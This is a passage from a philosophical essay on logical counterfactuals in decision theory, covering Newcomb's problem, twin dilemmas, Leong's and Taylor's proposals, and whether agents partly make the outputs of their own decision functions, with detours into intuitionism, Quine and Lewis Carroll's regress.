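She chooses A in either case, so both statements are true. If she has heard the first, she reasons that Player 1 would choose B if she chose B. If she has heard the second, she reasons that Player 1 would choose A whatever she chose. The situation is otherwise the same. Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are "more about your state of knowledge than the actual physical state of the universe".

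Chris Leong (2019) adds in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that the players can hear different things. If the first player hears that the second will choose A, and the second hears that they will both make the same choice, only the second thinks that their choices are linked. That would be odd if the link were simply that both players compute the same function.

The example is less conclusive than it looks because it doesn't specify how Player 1 decides. If both players run the same program, Player 2 learns of a real correspondence from the first statement but not from the second. If Player 1 picks A no matter what, the first statement is true only because Player 2 picks A too, and it misleads her about what would happen if she didn't. Her beliefs about the alternatives depend on what she has heard, but the link between the players may not depend on it. One commenter also objects that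 guaranteeing matching choices rules out two of the four outcomes and so changes the game.

### Forgetting in order to choose

Leong thinks that the scenarios an agent compares should be consistent. The agent lists the ones that fit what she knows and picks the best. This fails if she knows so much that only one scenario fits. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent sees the million. She can then infer that she will one-box, which leaves no other scenario to compare.

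Leong's remedy is to erase some of the agent's knowledge. If she forgets what she will do and that the box is full, two scenarios fit what she still knows. In one, an agent sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, an agent sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. She should therefore one-box.

The same method works for the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. An agent that knows it always takes the most money has only one consistent option. Leong has it forget this and remember only that it takes the $5 with some probability *p*. Its expected payoff is then 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*, which is highest when *p* is zero, so it takes the $10. It never has to suppose that it takes the $5 despite always taking the most money.

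The agent can also forget too much. Suppose one-boxers will next choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between $0 and $10,000,000. If she forgets that she prefers more money to less, she can't work out what either choice leads to, because some of the one-boxers she imagines take the $1,000 and others take the $2,000. Leong suggests that she compare policies that cover every choice she might face.

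The agent is trying to find out what would have been different if she had chosen differently, so she can't use that to decide what to forget.

### Leong's circle

Leong later came to think that this kind of circularity is unavoidable. He asks why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals. He could have expected the world to explode if he published his essay, or counted only two worlds as possible, ours and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. The obvious answer is that an agent who reasoned like this would do badly. He argues that this answer already relies on counterfactuals:

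1. A decision theory compares worlds, so it needs a set of worlds to count as possible.
2. We prefer one set to another because we think that agents who adopted it would do better.
3. To decide whether they would, we imagine agents with different sets in various circumstances. We are then already counting some worlds as possible.
4. An agent that uses a set *W* makes this comparison using *W*. It concludes that agents who adopt *W* choose best, except where another set would lead to the same choices.

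Leong accepts the circle because he thinks the alternative is to stop at an unjustified assumption, which seems no better. He also doubts that anyone can reason without some notion of possibility. For example, physicists imagine frictionless balls, and mathematicians divide proofs into cases, only one of which can be actual.

Leong compares his view to Immanuel Kant's. Kant held that space and time are part of how the mind organizes experience, and that we know about them independently of experience. But Leong points out that relativity led physicists to revise their ideas of both. He therefore lets evidence change an agent's starting assumptions. He also thinks evolution shaped our idea of possibility to fit the world, so the idea is not purely an invention. He admits that he doesn't know how to turn this into a concrete theory.

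### Following the implications of a decision

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor tries to avoid supposing that a fixed program has a different output. Her first alternative is "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. While the agent is still uncertain what it will do, it can consider what each act would imply. Under Taylor's "subjective implication decision theory", it chooses the act that it believes has the best implications.

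In one twin dilemma, an agent gets 10 if its twin cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. The agent believes that it and its twin run on separate computers that start in the same state, work the same way and receive the same inputs. These beliefs imply that the two will act alike, so cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 1, and the agent cooperates.

The theory's advice is close to EDT's. For example, Taylor says that an agent following it would pay the sender of the termite letter. In counterfactual mugging, the agent refuses to pay once it has seen the coin, although it would have decided to pay before the toss. She acknowledges that misleading proofs can fool the agent unless it follows a rule like Nesov's.

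Once the agent works out that its program one-boxes, these implications stop being informative, because "if I two-box, I get *x*" becomes trivially true for every *x*. Taylor saw this as a problem for judging other agents, since someone who has already worked out what an agent's program does can't use these conditionals to say whether the agent chose well.

### Source code that depends on the policy

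Her second alternative was meant to solve this problem. A robot learns that its source code is A, and then does X. Later it wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. Code A does X after those observations, so a robot that did Y would have had different code, say B, and would never have seen that its code was A. The robot can therefore imagine a consistent world, but the past in that world is different too, because its programmers wrote B and something must have led them to do so.

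Demski objects that such a world might be too different from ours to be a useful guide. Suppose a robot has chosen many times between a left path with a reward of 10 and a right path with a reward of 5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that would go right despite this experience. Perhaps programs like that mostly exist in worlds where the reward on the right is 100. The robot would then go right and get 5.

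Taylor agrees that this is a problem, but argues that it is less strange to imagine the robot having a different program than to imagine that a program which always picks the larger reward goes right. She concedes that her proposal doesn't determine which other program to imagine. A commenter suggests one exactly like A except that it does Y in this situation. This keeps the imagined world close to ours, but it adds a rule for choosing among programs, and Taylor observes that some ways of adding special cases to the code would be "stupid".

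She preferred this proposal to counterfactual nonrealism when she wrote the essay, but has since said that it works less well than she thought. One of her worries is that it needs a collection of deterministic universes containing different programs, rather than a single universe.

### The two bills in linear logic

Taylor tentatively returned to counterfactual nonrealism after she modelled the $5 and $10 choice in linear logic. In ordinary logic, one can use a premise repeatedly. Linear logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006), emphasizes the role of formulas as resources. Using a premise normally uses it up, just as someone with $1 can buy a candy bar or a gumball, but not both.

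Let → mean "can be exchanged for" and ⊗ mean "together with". The agent's program is *M*. Taylor's model has four rules:

- *Take five:* Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ "I took five"
- *Take ten:* Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ "I took ten"
- *Program five:* "I took five" → "*M* returns five"
- *Program ten:* "I took ten" → "*M* returns ten"

The last two rules express the assumption that the agent always does what its program returns. It reasons as follows:

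1. It has one Start, and looks for a proof that exchanges it for as much money as possible.
2. *Take five* gives a proof that ends with $5, and *Take ten* gives one that ends with $10. Both proofs are valid, but it can carry out only one of them, because each uses up Start.
3. It carries out the second proof and takes the $10.
4. It now has "I took ten", so it can use *Program ten* to conclude that *M* returns ten.

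The agent can't use the rules about *M* until it has acted, so it never proves beforehand that it can't take one of the bills. Taylor infers that counterfactuals exist in the agent's reasoning about the world but not in the world itself. There can't be both a fact about what happens if the agent takes the $5 and a fact about what happens if it takes the $10, because stating both would use Start twice. But the proof system lets the agent construct a proof about either action.

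One reader of Taylor's analysis asks what linear logic adds, since known methods already deal with misleading proofs. Taylor answers that her model needs no infinite search for proofs and handles a series of choices more elegantly. The reader also points out that an agent that could use "my program one-boxes" only once couldn't apply it to both its own act and the prediction. Taylor's model avoids this problem because it lets the agent reuse facts about what *M* returns.

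A more serious limitation, which Taylor mentions, is that the model fails if *M* has to answer within a fixed number of steps, and most practical programs have some kind of deadline. The agent could then run *M* for that many steps, find out what it was going to do, and do the opposite.

### The epistemic criterion

Another proposal, the epistemic criterion, counts a logical counterfactual as valid for an agent if and only if it is consistent with what the agent explicitly knows. Explicit knowledge includes only what the agent has already worked out or could work out with negligible effort.

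Someone who hasn't factored 3871 may suppose that it is prime. She can infer that no whole number between 1 and 3871 divides it, but she sees no connection between the supposition and most other facts about numbers, so her other beliefs don't change. If she then discovers that 3871 = 7 × 553, she discards the supposition and everything she inferred from it. Similarly, until an agent finishes computing its decision function, it may suppose that the function has any output it hasn't yet ruled out.

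The criterion is meant to stop a false supposition from implying everything, but it works only until the agent notices the contradiction. An agent that examines its suppositions more carefully has to give them up sooner. The criterion also determines which suppositions the agent may make, but not which conclusions it should draw from them. To conclude that the prediction would change, the agent must already know that the predictor has modelled its function.

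Leong's method and the criterion differ when an agent already knows too much. Under the criterion, an agent that knows it will take the $10 can't validly suppose that it takes the $5. Under Leong's method, the agent erases that knowledge and compares the two options again. The reinterpretation account of counterpossibles allows the supposition without erasing any knowledge, because the agent can change what "my function" means.

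### Whether any set of worlds would do

If agents always endorse the set of worlds they already use, an agent who believes in the fountains of gold can defend her set just as Leong defends his. One reader of his work replies by comparing counterfactuals to probabilities. Many people regard probabilities as subjective, but we still can't believe whatever we like, because our probabilities must be consistent with one another. Similarly, a counterfactual about the action you actually take should match the result you actually get.

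This requirement excludes some sets of worlds, but not all the crazy ones. Someone who thinks that the world would explode if he published his essay won't publish it, so he will never see that he was wrong. To learn from the fact that other people's essays haven't blown anything up, he would have to assume that his is relevantly like theirs. Taylor similarly argues, in a discussion with Leong, that we can't decide between two theories about an act by observing a single situation in which nobody performs it. We need several situations and an assumption that they are alike.

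Step 4 of Leong's argument is also too strong. A causal theorist who could choose an agent's program before the prediction in Newcomb's problem would install one that one-boxes, even though she takes both boxes herself. So her way of constructing counterfactuals doesn't always lead her to recommend that others construct them the same way. The circle leaves some room for criticism, though probably not enough to single out one set of worlds.

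### Success as a test

One might instead settle the question by seeing which agents do well. In 2022, Leong offered $1,000 for the best essay on his circle. The winner, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, argues that causality is real even though we made counterfactuals up. Part of the argument is that the universe seems to have started with low entropy (roughly, little disorder), which has been rising ever since. If the universe had instead developed backwards from its final state, that state would have had to be one of the very few that lead back to an orderly beginning.

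On this view, evolution selects among ways of deciding whether or not anyone can say what would have happened otherwise. Organisms with slightly different DNA actually exist, and some leave more descendants than others. If those that reason causally leave more, causal reasoning becomes common.

The essay also sketches a proof about artificial agents. Take two programs that behave identically except that one follows CDT in more of its decisions. That program will do better on average, provided that three assumptions hold:

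- The programs affect the world only through their outputs.
- They have unlimited computing power.
- We judge them only by the consequences of running them.

The first assumption excludes the cases that divide decision theorists. If a program's code is public, a predictor can read it, and the program may face something like Newcomb's problem. The essay acknowledges this, and also that some circularity may return when we explain why the successful organisms succeeded.

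Judging by success also requires a way to measure it. Causal theorists accept that one-boxers leave richer, but they compare what each agent received with what she could have taken from the same boxes, and by that measure every one-boxer got $1,000 less than she could have. A commenter on the prize-winning essay concludes that deciding which theory performs better is as hard as choosing a decision theory. That seems right for Newcomb's problem, but a lack of success can still count against the fountains of gold, since a follower of either theory who went looking for them would get nothing.

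### Whether agents can still disagree

Suppose two agents count different worlds as possible. One says that the million would have been missing if she had two-boxed, and the other denies it. If each is only describing her own construction, they don't seem to contradict each other. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* accepts something like this. It denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better, and compares the debate to one about the best programming language rather than one about the chemical structure of benzene.

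People do argue sensibly about programming languages, because they can agree on a task and see which language suits it. Different descriptions of the same thing can also have different consequences. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* gives the example of a current source, a device that keeps an electric current constant whatever is connected to it. One engineer may treat the current as fixed and the voltage as its effect. Another may say that the device adjusts its voltage to keep the current constant, so voltage still causes current. Their predictions agree in normal use. But a real device can supply only so much voltage, and the second description makes it easier to see why the current will drop when more is needed.

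Newcomb's problem has no similar test if both agents already agree about how the predictor works and how much everyone wins. A commenter on Taylor's essay suggests that the better-informed agent is "more right". This helps when one agent has missed something, such as the predictor having a copy of her program. But an agent who knows everything about a deterministic program knows that it has only one possible output. If more knowledge always made an agent's view of the alternatives more accurate, the most accurate view would contain no alternatives.

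### What the agents leave alone

One can accept all of these proposals and remain a realist about logic. An agent may decide which alternatives to compare without deciding what any function outputs, just as surveyors decided where to put zero longitude without deciding how far Paris is from London. Taylor's argument for varying the source code depends on the assumption that code A does X after the robot's observations and could not do anything else. Leong says that it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what mathematics would be like if 1 + 1 were 3, although we can construct a system in which we do something like pretending that it is. By the epistemic criterion, someone can validly suppose that 3871 is prime even though it is divisible by 7.

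A commenter on the Cooperation Game pictures everything that follows from an agent's axioms as an infinite tree. In this picture, the theorems that the agent will prove before it decides form a finite tree inside the infinite one. The agent can change the shape of the finite tree by choosing which directions to explore, but the infinite tree stays the same.

Taylor's linear logic has a rule, *Program ten*, that leads from the agent's act to a mathematical fact about *M*. She describes the rule as showing what the agent can be sure of after it acts, which is different from saying that the act makes the fact true. Her model also implies that if the agent never acts, *M* never returns anything. The rules are compatible with both a constructivist explanation, that *M* returns nothing because the agent doesn't act, and a realist one, that the agent doesn't act because *M* returns nothing.

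## Whether agents could partly make logic itself

A constructivist needs a reason to think that the program in Taylor's linear-logic model returns nothing because the agent never acts, and not the other way round. The success of logical decision theories might seem to be such a reason, since agents who treat a function's output as something they decide usually win a million dollars in Newcomb's problem.

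### The argument in steps

One can turn this thought into an argument:

1. To choose well in the twin dilemma and in Newcomb's problem, an agent needs the output of a function to vary with her reasoning.
2. It has to be one output for her and for her twin or predictor, and what makes it one is a correspondence between their reasoning.
3. Correspondences hold among agents because of how those agents reason.
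4. So agents partly make the logical fact about what the function outputs.

This argument is a reconstruction, and nobody in the debate seems to assert its conclusion outright, though a few statements come close. Yudkowsky claims that an agent can determine a logical fact about the past. Nesov's *Ambient Decision Theory* describes a variant of UDT that emphasizes how an agent "can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines".

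Suppose the definition is "the payoff that this world program outputs". It picks out 1,000,000 if the agent one-boxes and 1,000 if the agent two-boxes. An agent who one-boxes controls which number the definition picks out without creating that number, much as voters control whom "the winner of the election" picks out without creating the candidate. But the election could have gone the other way, whereas the world program contains the agent's code and could only ever have had one output. "Control" may therefore mean only that the agent's deliberation explains which number it is, as on the explanatory reading.

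### Where the output has to vary

The first premise is unclear about whether the output has to vary in reality or only in the agent's model. A follower of FDT only needs to vary it in her model to compare her options, and the function itself can stay the same.

An agent can often just suppose that she is a different kind of agent, as Schwarz and Kocurek suggest, which is an ordinary supposition. The exception is the case of a twin whose program arose independently, where she needs to suppose something impossible. But even if that supposition is useful, it doesn't follow that what she supposes could have been true.

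The online essay *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that FDT can't avoid metaphysical claims. In its example, someone creates an AI and immediately blackmails it, before it can modify itself or commit to anything. Agents who refuse to pay do better because blackmailers tend to leave them alone. That is a good reason to become such an agent in advance, but this AI never had the chance. According to the essay, refusing makes sense for this AI only given some further claim about reality, such as that it might be inside an abstract computation and not in the situation it seems to see. The essay criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for leaving such claims unstated.

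Even if that is right, it doesn't favour constructivism. An agent can be inside an abstract computation only if abstract computations exist, which sounds much more like realism. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai comments that ignoring one's ordinary observations fits very well with Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us. He finds it much less clear which metaphysics suits an agent who also ignores logical facts she has learned. So the first premise may commit FDT to some metaphysics, but nobody has shown that it must be constructivism.

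### What a function outputs and what computes it

The second premise conflates two easily separated facts. Let *f* be the function the agent actually computes, and suppose *f* outputs one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

| Fact | Could it have been otherwise? | What could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| *f* outputs one-boxing in Newcomb's problem | No | Nothing |
| The agent computes *f* | Yes | A different upbringing, or a persuasive lecture on CDT |
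| The predictor's model computes *f* | Yes | Poor information about the agent |
| The prediction matches the agent's act | Yes | A fault in the model or in the agent |

As a function, *f* pairs each input with exactly one output, and no agent has to do anything to make this so. A correspondence between the agent and the predictor helps explain why both are connected to *f*, and therefore why the prediction matches the act. Similarly, someone who closes one eye makes the number of her open eyes odd, but she doesn't make 1 an odd number.

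Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair. They accept that an agent's complaint that she has no say in which decision procedure she implements may have some merit, but they reject the complaint that she has no say in which action she outputs. If "having a say" meant that things could have been otherwise, the table would suggest almost the reverse, because she could have had a different procedure, but the procedure she actually has could not have had a different output. Their position makes more sense if an agent has a say in her action because her deliberation produces it. She can have a say in that sense without making any fact about *f*.

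The most promising case of an agent settling more than which function she computes is a person who is undecided between decision theories. Kocurek describes a decision algorithm roughly as a rule that encodes how an agent is disposed to deliberate. Suppose that someone's dispositions so far fit both *f*, which one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and *g*, which differs from *f* only in that it two-boxes there. If nothing about her yet determines which function she will follow, her deliberation today can settle that she follows *f*. That is a real achievement and perhaps an important one, but she has settled only which function describes her, because what each function does in Newcomb's problem was already fixed.

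Her case also doesn't help FDT much. If nothing about her settled the matter until today, yesterday's predictor had nothing to model and could only guess. The more an agent has left to settle, the less reason she has to think that the prediction depends on what she decides. At the other extreme, a predictor can model a deterministic program perfectly, but the program's code has already settled which function it computes.

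People can also settle what their words mean, which sometimes looks like settling a mathematical fact. In *What can we mean?*, Restall (2024) asks what a calculator has to do to count as doing arithmetic. Its outputs have to agree with some recognizable theory of numbers, and more than one such theory exists. Peano arithmetic starts from zero and the operation of adding one. "Neo-Fregean" arithmetic starts from counting, where two collections have the same number if their members can be paired off with none left over.

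Peano arithmetic and neo-Fregean arithmetic both yield 345 × 678 = 233,910, but they differ on whether any number equals itself plus one. No number does in Peano arithmetic, but the number of all the whole numbers does in neo-Fregean arithmetic, because the whole numbers can be paired with the whole numbers and one extra object (0 with the extra object, 1 with 0, 2 with 1, and so on). Restall thinks a competent speaker's concept of number might not settle the question.

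A community could settle whether a number can be its own successor by deciding how to use the word "number". This is about as close as ordinary life comes to people making a mathematical fact. But they would be deciding only what the question means. Under either meaning, the answer follows from the theory, so people who adopted the Peano concept couldn't then decide that some number is its own successor.

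Yudkowsky defended realism about arithmetic in a 2008 essay, *Math is Subjunctively Objective*, well before he and Soares wrote about FDT. He asks the reader to imagine a future self who is convinced that 2 + 3 = 6, and whether 2 + 3 would then be 6. The reader counts some imagined dots and gets five. A sceptic objects that the reader counted them with his present brain, so he naturally gets the same answer and has the illusion that the sum is independent of every brain. Yudkowsky replies that the sceptic has explained why we hold the belief but hasn't shown that it is an illusion. He argues that because 2 + 3 = 5 doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, five is the right answer to get when imagining people who think otherwise.

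This reply won't persuade a sceptic, because it assumes the independence he doubts. But a constructivist about decisions gains little by agreeing with him. His doubt applies as much to 2 + 3 as to the output of *f*, so she couldn't use it to show that agents make only the facts about their own decision functions.

### Mathematicians who tie truth to proof

If she extends her view to all of arithmetic, she has allies among the intuitionists. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer founded intuitionism, the best-known form of constructivism in mathematics, in the early twentieth century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in mathematics* describes it as the view that the mind creates mathematics. On this view, a mathematical statement is true only if someone has carried out a construction that realizes its truth. Brouwer's student Arend Heyting gave intuitionism a formal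 logic, which the British philosopher Michael Dummett later defended with arguments about meaning. As Restall explains, Dummett thought that realists and their opponents could both accept the principles of this logic, whereas classical logic favors realism.

The logic explains each connective by what would count as a proof:

- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them.
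- A proof of "if A, then B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "not A" is a method that would turn any proof of A into a proof of a contradiction.

On this account, "A or not A" is not a general law, because when A is an unsolved problem, we may have neither a proof of A nor a proof that A leads to a contradiction. This way of reasoning has recently become more popular for practical reasons. Restall points out that Agda and Lean, two programs that mathematicians use to check proofs, are intuitionistic at their core and make classical principles optional.

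If we know that a function *f* finishes its calculation, an intuitionist accepts that *f* either outputs one-boxing in Newcomb's problem or doesn't, even before anybody runs it. Running *f* and looking at the result is certain to give us a proof that it outputs one-boxing or a proof that it doesn't. For Dummett, having such a method is enough to assert that one or the other holds. So this case doesn't supply the unfinished logical facts that a constructivist might hope to find.

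Suppose a different program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, two-boxes if it finds one, and otherwise runs forever. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so an intuitionist won't assert that the program either two-boxes or never does. But an agent who has to take one box or both is not running a program like that.

There is a further obstacle, even for unsolved problems. Restall notes that an intuitionist can't consistently deny "A or not A" either. The proof is short:

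1. Suppose that "A or not A" is false.
2. If A were true, "A or not A" would be true. So A isn't true, which gives us "not A".
3. But "not A" is enough to make "A or not A" true, which contradicts the supposition.
4. So "A or not A" isn't false.

In classical logic we could conclude that it is true. An intuitionist stops at step 4, because she doesn't accept that whatever isn't false is true. She may decline to say that a function either yields cooperation or doesn't, but she can't say that it does neither. The constitutive reading seems to require saying that it does neither, since on that reading the fact is incomplete until someone finishes reasoning. Realists agree that the fact is incomplete if this only means that nobody has worked out the answer yet.

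Brouwer gives the constructivist more support than Dummett does, because he ties truth to what someone has done and not just to what a method would deliver. Late in his career he distinguished statements that nobody has proved or refuted but that a known method can decide. On a strict version of his view, which is very close to the constitutive reading, "*f* outputs one-boxing" belongs to this group until somebody runs *f*, and it becomes true when the calculation ends.

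In Newcomb's problem, however, on this view the predictor rather than the agent makes it true that *f* outputs one-boxing, because a predictor who simulates the agent runs *f* first. By the time the agent looks at the boxes, she can only repeat the construction. If truth is relative to each mind, the statement isn't true for her until she completes the construction herself, but the truth she then makes isn't the one the predictor used to fill the box.

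Brouwer's view also doesn't let the agent complete the fact however she likes. He accepted infinite sequences whose terms a mathematician freely chooses one by one, which are perhaps the clearest example in mathematics of facts that somebody makes by deciding. But he distinguished them from sequences that follow a rule. A decision function follows a rule at every step, so an agent who runs it correctly has no terms to choose. Since Brouwer thought of mathematics as the work of an individual mind, his view doesn't suggest that correspondences between minds contribute anything.

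### Achilles, the tortoise and the twin

The third premise is right that correspondences come from how agents reason, but logic also helps explain them. Two FairBots cooperate because of how each responds to proofs and because of Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently adopt the same decision theory, and suggest that mathematical structures might "underlie or explain the convergence". If a piece of mathematics explains why the agents match, their matching can hardly explain that piece of mathematics.

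An old puzzle about inference makes the difficulty more general. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll has the tortoise accept two premises about a triangle:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The tortoise doesn't yet accept Z, the claim that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles says that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The tortoise asks him to write that down as a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C too but still not Z, because it hasn't yet accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as well, and the list of premises never ends. Adding premises can't replace the act of inferring a conclusion from them.

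The American philosopher W. V. Quine used a similar regress in *Truth by Convention* (1936) against the idea that logical truths hold because people have adopted conventions. There are infinitely many logical truths, so people can't adopt a separate convention for each one. They need general conventions, such as "every statement of this form is true". To apply such a convention to a particular statement, someone has to reason that every statement of the form is true, that this statement has the form, and that it is therefore true. That reasoning already uses logic, so conventions can't be the source of all logic.

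Correspondences run into the same problem. Consider a simple inference about Newcomb's problem:

1. The predictor's model outputs whatever the agent's reasoning concludes.
2. The agent's reasoning concludes that she should one-box.
3. So the predictor's model outputs one-boxing.

The correspondence in the first line gives the agent a reason to one-box only if the third line follows from the first two. Suppose a constructivist says that it follows because of a wider correspondence among everyone who reasons this way. Then this wider correspondence has to imply that the inference is good, which requires another logical step, and another correspondence to support that step.

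She can reply that agents simply reason alike, without having to state their correspondences or deduce anything from them. Quine considered a similar reply on behalf of conventions, that people might adopt them through their behaviour without putting them into words. He worried that an unspoken, undeliberate "convention" would explain nothing that the behaviour didn't already explain. The reply suits correspondences better, because two calculators can match without anybody describing the match.

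But people have made only finitely many calculations, and logic also covers the ones no one has made. Agents' past reasoning can settle what *f* outputs on an untried input only if it has a consequence for that input. Whether it has one is itself a question of logic, and the reply leaves open who made the answer to that question.

A more cautious constructivist would say that basic logic and arithmetic hold whatever anyone does, and that agents make only the outputs of decision functions. A very simple decision function, for example, compares the expected values of the two acts and outputs the act with the higher one. Its definition and the fact that $990,000 is more than $11,000 imply that it outputs one-boxing. If logic and arithmetic hold whatever anyone does, then the function also outputs one-boxing whatever anyone does. A more complicated function takes more steps, but they are all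 of the same kind. Exempting basic logic and arithmetic therefore avoids the regress but leaves agents nothing to make.

The agent seems able to avoid this problem only by denying that the consequences of settled facts are settled before someone draws them. That returns her to Brouwer's position, and the predictor draws the consequences before she does. The other two readings of dependence don't have this problem. On the epistemic reading, the agent uses logic to think about her options and makes no claim about where logic comes from. On the explanatory reading, her function yields one-boxing because of the comparison it makes, but the comparison need not create the rules it follows.

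### Necessary facts that depend on something

Another objection is that logical facts are necessary. If one thing depends on another, it seems that changing the second should change the first. But nothing would change the output of *f*, so the output can't depend on anything, including an agent.

Mathematical explanation provides a good reply. The philosopher Marc Lange discusses an example about the keys of a calculator, which are arranged like this:

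| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

On a calculator keypad, typing the three digits of a row, column or long diagonal in order from either end, and then in reverse, gives a six-digit number. The bottom row gives 123321, the left-hand column gives 147741 from the bottom up, and one of the diagonals gives 159951. There are 16 such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37. Someone can prove this with 16 divisions, but the result will still look like a coincidence.

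It isn't one. In every case the three digits go up or down in equal steps, so we can write them as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The six-digit number is then

111,111*a* + 12,210*d* = 1,221 × (91*a* + 10*d*)

and 1,221 is 33 × 37. The numbers are all divisible by 37 because of the equal steps. None of this could have been otherwise, yet the equal steps explain the divisibility in a way that the 16 divisions don't. So a necessary fact can depend on something, in the sense that something explains it.

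Hebbar's logical causality is meant to be a dependence of this kind. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* also applies the term to sentences about whole numbers, though it concedes that it makes no sense to say that one such sentence causes, in the ordinary way, another to be true.

This reply saves the explanatory reading, at least if an abstract sequence of steps does the explaining, but it doesn't yet help constructivists. In Lange's example, one mathematical fact explains another. An agent's thinking on a particular occasion is an event that might never have happened, and it is harder to see how such an event could explain something that had to be true.

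Still, a necessary truth might hold because of a contingent fact. "Either it is raining in Lisbon or it isn't" is a necessary truth, and many philosophers who work on grounding hold that a true "or" statement is true because of whichever half is true. On this view, when it is raining in Lisbon, the necessary truth holds because of the rain, which is contingent. A constructivist could say that, in the same way, *f* outputs one-boxing because the agent reasoned as she did.

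But the statement about Lisbon is necessary because it doesn't need the rain. On dry days, the absence of rain makes it true instead. Similarly, if the agent's reasoning makes it true that *f* outputs one-boxing, something else has to make it true in every possible world where she doesn't reason. Her twin might do so in some of those worlds, but in others no one reasons at all, so something other than an agent has to make it true there. The abstract steps from the definition of *f* to its output are the obvious candidate. If those steps are enough in a world without agents, it is hard to say what her reasoning adds in a world where she exists.

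She could instead weaken the claim of necessity. Perhaps *f* has no output in a world where nobody runs it, and it is necessary only that *f* never outputs anything except one-boxing. This position is consistent, but she needs to explain why *f* never outputs two-boxing in any world where somebody runs it. The natural answer is that the definition of *f* doesn't allow it, which is what a realist would say.

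### One fact and many makers

Even in our own world, the agent is not the only one who runs her function. Her twin runs it, the predictor's simulation may run it, and for all anyone knows, some creature in another galaxy may too. If any one of them is enough to make the logical fact, none of the others is needed, and for each of them it is just as reasonable to say that the others made it.

The best reply is that agents make logical facts jointly. Many things have a large number of makers, none of them indispensable. Thousands of traders set the price of wheat, and it would hardly have changed if one of them had stayed at home. Millions of speakers give a word its meaning. We don't expect to find one person who set the price or fixed the meaning, so perhaps we shouldn't expect to find a single maker of a logical fact either. This reply also fits the mutual-dependence picture, on which the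 connection between agents is more basic than the function they share.

Traders and speakers, however, can disagree among themselves. Some traders want a higher price and some a lower one, and the actual price reflects how they all behave. The agents who run *f* can't disagree about its output in this way. If one of them gets two-boxing, she has made a mistake or was running some other function, and her result has no effect on what *f* outputs. Before we can count someone among the agents who make that output what it is, we need to know that she is running *f* correctly, and this requires a standard for what running *f* correctly would yield. Whatever provides that standard seems to have fixed the output already.

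Joint making also makes it hard to say when the fact is complete. If it is complete only when everyone who will ever run *f* has finished, it may still be incomplete long after the agent has collected her winnings. If it is complete as soon as the first of them finishes, there may be no answer to who finished first. According to special relativity, when two events are too far apart for a signal to get from one to the other, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which happened first, and neither is wrong. If the agent and her twin finish deliberating at about the same moment in different galaxies, some observers could conclude that she makes the fact and her twin conforms to it, while others could conclude the reverse.

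A constructivist could answer that the making doesn't happen at any time, and that all the computations of *f*, past and future, together support a timeless fact. This answer avoids the trouble with relativity but gives up the idea that the output is unfinished while the agent deliberates. That idea is why the constitutive reading appealed to someone who feels that she is deciding something.

On the epistemic reading, agents make nothing, so it doesn't matter how many of them run *f*. Each sets a variable in her own model. On the explanatory reading, the answer depends on what explains the output. If it is each agent's thinking as a particular event, the output has as many rival explanations as there are agents, and an agent who learned of one more twin would have to share the credit with it. If it is the abstract sequence of steps, there is only one explanation, and the agent, her twin and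 the predictor's simulation all go through it. Soares takes this view when he says that the calculation two players share controls them both. The agent can still say that the output depends on her reasoning, provided that she means the reasoning itself and not the fact that she did it.
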